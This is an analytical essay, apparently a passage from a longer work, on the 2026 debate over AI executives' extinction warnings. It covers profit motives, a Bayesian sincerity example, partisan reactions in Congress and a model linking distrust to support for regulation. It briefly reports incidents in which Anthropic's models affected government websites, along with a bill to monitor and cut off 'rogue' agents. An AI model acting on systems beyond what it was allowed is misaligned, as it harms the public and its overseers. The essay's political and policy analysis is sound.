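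Some signers did not share the letter's framing but signed because they wanted to set the agenda by getting AI companies, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Alan Winfield said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not.

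The interviews suggest that a commercial plot is unlikely to explain the letter as a whole, since few of the people interviewed would gain from making AI seem powerful. They also show that a signature is poor evidence that the signer feared extinction. A reader who took the letter to mean that a thousand experts expected doom was mistaken, but that does not mean anyone lied for money. The sample is small, and the people who replied may differ from those who did not. The interviews also provide no evidence about Musk's motives.

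### How a sincere warning can also pay

Someone who expects AI to surpass people at almost everything has reason both to fear it and to invest in it. It is therefore unsurprising that many of the people most worried about AI also own part of an AI company, and their profiting from it does not show that they are lying.

Profit does make their warnings less informative about what they believe. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds that a speaker is sincere as follows:

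odds after = odds before × P(warning if sincere) / P(warning if insincere)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an executive is sincere, and that a sincere executive would issue a warning 80 percent of the time. If warning people brings no benefit, an insincere executive might do it only 10 percent of the time, and a warning then raises the chance of sincerity to 89 percent. If it helps to sell shares, an insincere executive might do it 60 percent of the time, and a warning raises the chance only to 57 percent. Amodei's comments in 2013 resemble the first case, while his essay of September 2026, two months before Anthropic's stock-market listing, may be closer to the second.

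It is uncertain whether the warnings helped to sell shares. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) spoke to analysts in the week of Coxon's resignation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He also said that a company wants attention before a listing. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute their own stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about extinction than about an ordinary technical failure.

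Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 19 November, and they closed 17 percent higher that day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings evidently did not scare investors away. But they may not have attracted investors either, because Anthropic's sales were growing very fast.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest instead that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. A company seeking relief from the cost of the race would normally say different things from one trying to impress investors with its growth. Since critics can find a selfish reason for either message, statements alone can't show whether the warnings are self-interested. What people give up is better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused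 to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

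The center complained that Amodei had not acted on his own warning. It could hardly object to the warning itself, having organised the extinction statement he signed in 2023. The signers ranged from Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence, to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't have agreed about the danger. Amodei could answer that less careful rivals would carry on without Anthropic, but by that reasoning a company could keep doing what it says is dangerous for as long as any rival does.

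### Messengers and party loyalty

Listeners may react to who is speaking before they consider whether the person is sincere. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a 2026 article by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff on American state legislatures, argues that a new issue can become partisan in four ways. Advocates may define the problem in terms already associated with one party, such as racial justice. They may propose a remedy that one party dislikes, or place the issue in a policy area where the parties already fight. They may also rely on messengers whom one party distrusts, and the article's examples are civil rights groups and technology executives.

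Researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021. Only 129 offices took part, under 2 percent, though they came from 44 states. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to something looser, compared with only 38 percent of Republicans.

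Legislators in the survey also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest difference between the parties. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average.

Two of the four case studies suggest that speakers' interests matter in practice. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on how insurers use AI. Insurance and business groups testified against it, 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations testified for it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it, including some who had loudly opposed the insurance bill.

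The two bills also dealt with different subjects. The insurance debate centred on racial discrimination, which was only one of several concerns about facial recognition. The insurance bill's opponents were companies that used AI rather than sold it. The academics may therefore have had little effect on the result. The evidence about technology executives is weaker still. Jacobson and colleagues include them in their theory, but the survey asked about private companies in general and took place more than a year before the 2023 letters.

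In this survey, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to listen to companies. If that had still been true of AI companies in 2026, a warning from Amodei or Altman should have appealed more to Republicans.

### Washington in autumn 2026

Many Republicans instead suspected a trick. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Representative Troy Downing of Montana, who said the executives could stop the work "in their own shops" and concluded that "there's something else going on". Representative Brad Knott of North Carolina was sceptical of big businesses that "want to leverage big government to suppress competition". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who seemed to trust the technology but deeply distrusted the largest companies that make it.

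Republicans were divided, however. More than a dozen told MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte of California wanted Congress to act quickly because of recent "warning shots". Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer in promoting a bill on "rogue" agents. Under the bill, a federal agency would write standards that let organisations identify and monitor every AI agent on their networks and cut off its access. The incidents gave Obernolte and Lawler a reason to act that did not depend on trusting Amodei or Altman.

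Some reluctance came from doubts about Congress's ability to legislate on AI, rather than about the speakers' motives. Prior quotes one Republican who thought the subject was too complex for Congress to act on that year, and another who wanted a "kill switch" for AI but doubted that Congress had the expertise to write the rules.

In a letter to Amodei on 5 October, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused him of hypocrisy. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI would go "really, really badly", and wanted him to say more about how it could defend the country.

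There is no financial contradiction here. If AI destroys civilization, no other investment will help, so a buyer can value the shares by what happens in the other 75 percent of cases. Moreno's point works better as a moral objection to profiting from a product one considers so dangerous. But that objection applies to selling the product at least as much as to warning about it, and Moreno asked Amodei to change only the warnings.

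Bill Gates's experience suggests that a smaller commercial interest would not have stopped critics from dismissing the warnings. He had held no formal post at Microsoft since 2020, although his fortune came from the company. When he warned that AI could lead to "a billion deaths", some senators called it fearmongering and others demanded regulation. WFMD's *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026) reports that the split followed party lines.

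By late October both parties were complaining about the AI executives. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers were tired of hearing them alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" while trying to sell AI to the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe."

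Officials also complained about how Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had affected government websites. Amodei did not mention the incidents when he met Trump in late September, and the company told officials about them on 8 October. One official told Curi that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the government as soon as its reviews were complete. This kind of distrust could have arisen even if Amodei had never warned of extinction.

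### When distrust leads to regulation

Curtis and Khanna both distrusted the executives, but distrust can push people in opposite directions on regulation. In a simple model, let T be a person's distrust of AI companies, B the belief that AI is dangerous, and S support for regulating it:

B = B₀ − kT

S = a + bB + cT

where B₀ is what the person would believe without any distrust, a is a constant, and k measures how much distrust weakens the companies' warnings. The number b is how much a belief in danger raises support for regulation, and c is the direct effect of distrust. One more unit of distrust therefore changes support by c − bk.

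People who disbelieve a warning see less need for rules, so disbelief reduces support for regulation. Distrust of the speakers can also raise or lower support, depending on who people think will control the rules. Khanna expects regulation to restrain billionaires, so for him distrust of them is a reason to want more of it. Knott expects large companies to use regulation against small ones, so for him distrust is a reason to want less.

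Democrats in Congress mostly reasoned like Khanna. In early October Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the Trump administration whether lobbying had weakened its plans for testing AI. They cited accounts that a May draft had required a 60-day government evaluation of new models and allowed officials to block dangerous ones, according to 李's Chinese news report *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. The scheme became voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The senators concluded that voluntary promises from such companies could not replace binding rules.

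Researchers could measure the two effects in a survey experiment by varying the speaker, telling only some respondents about the speaker's shares, and asking separately how dangerous AI is and how strictly the government should regulate it. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Schiff and Schiff varied the speaker.

Without such an experiment, the quotations from Congress are the main evidence. Democrats who distrusted the speakers supported stricter rules, while distrustful Republicans such as Knott and Downing opposed them. Distrust may have caused neither position. Democrats already favoured formal regulation more than Republicans did in 2021, and politicians may cite the executives' motives to defend views they already held. Demand for regulation continued despite the distrust. In late November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely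 release their strongest internal models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading Democrats responded by calling for new restrictions on AI.
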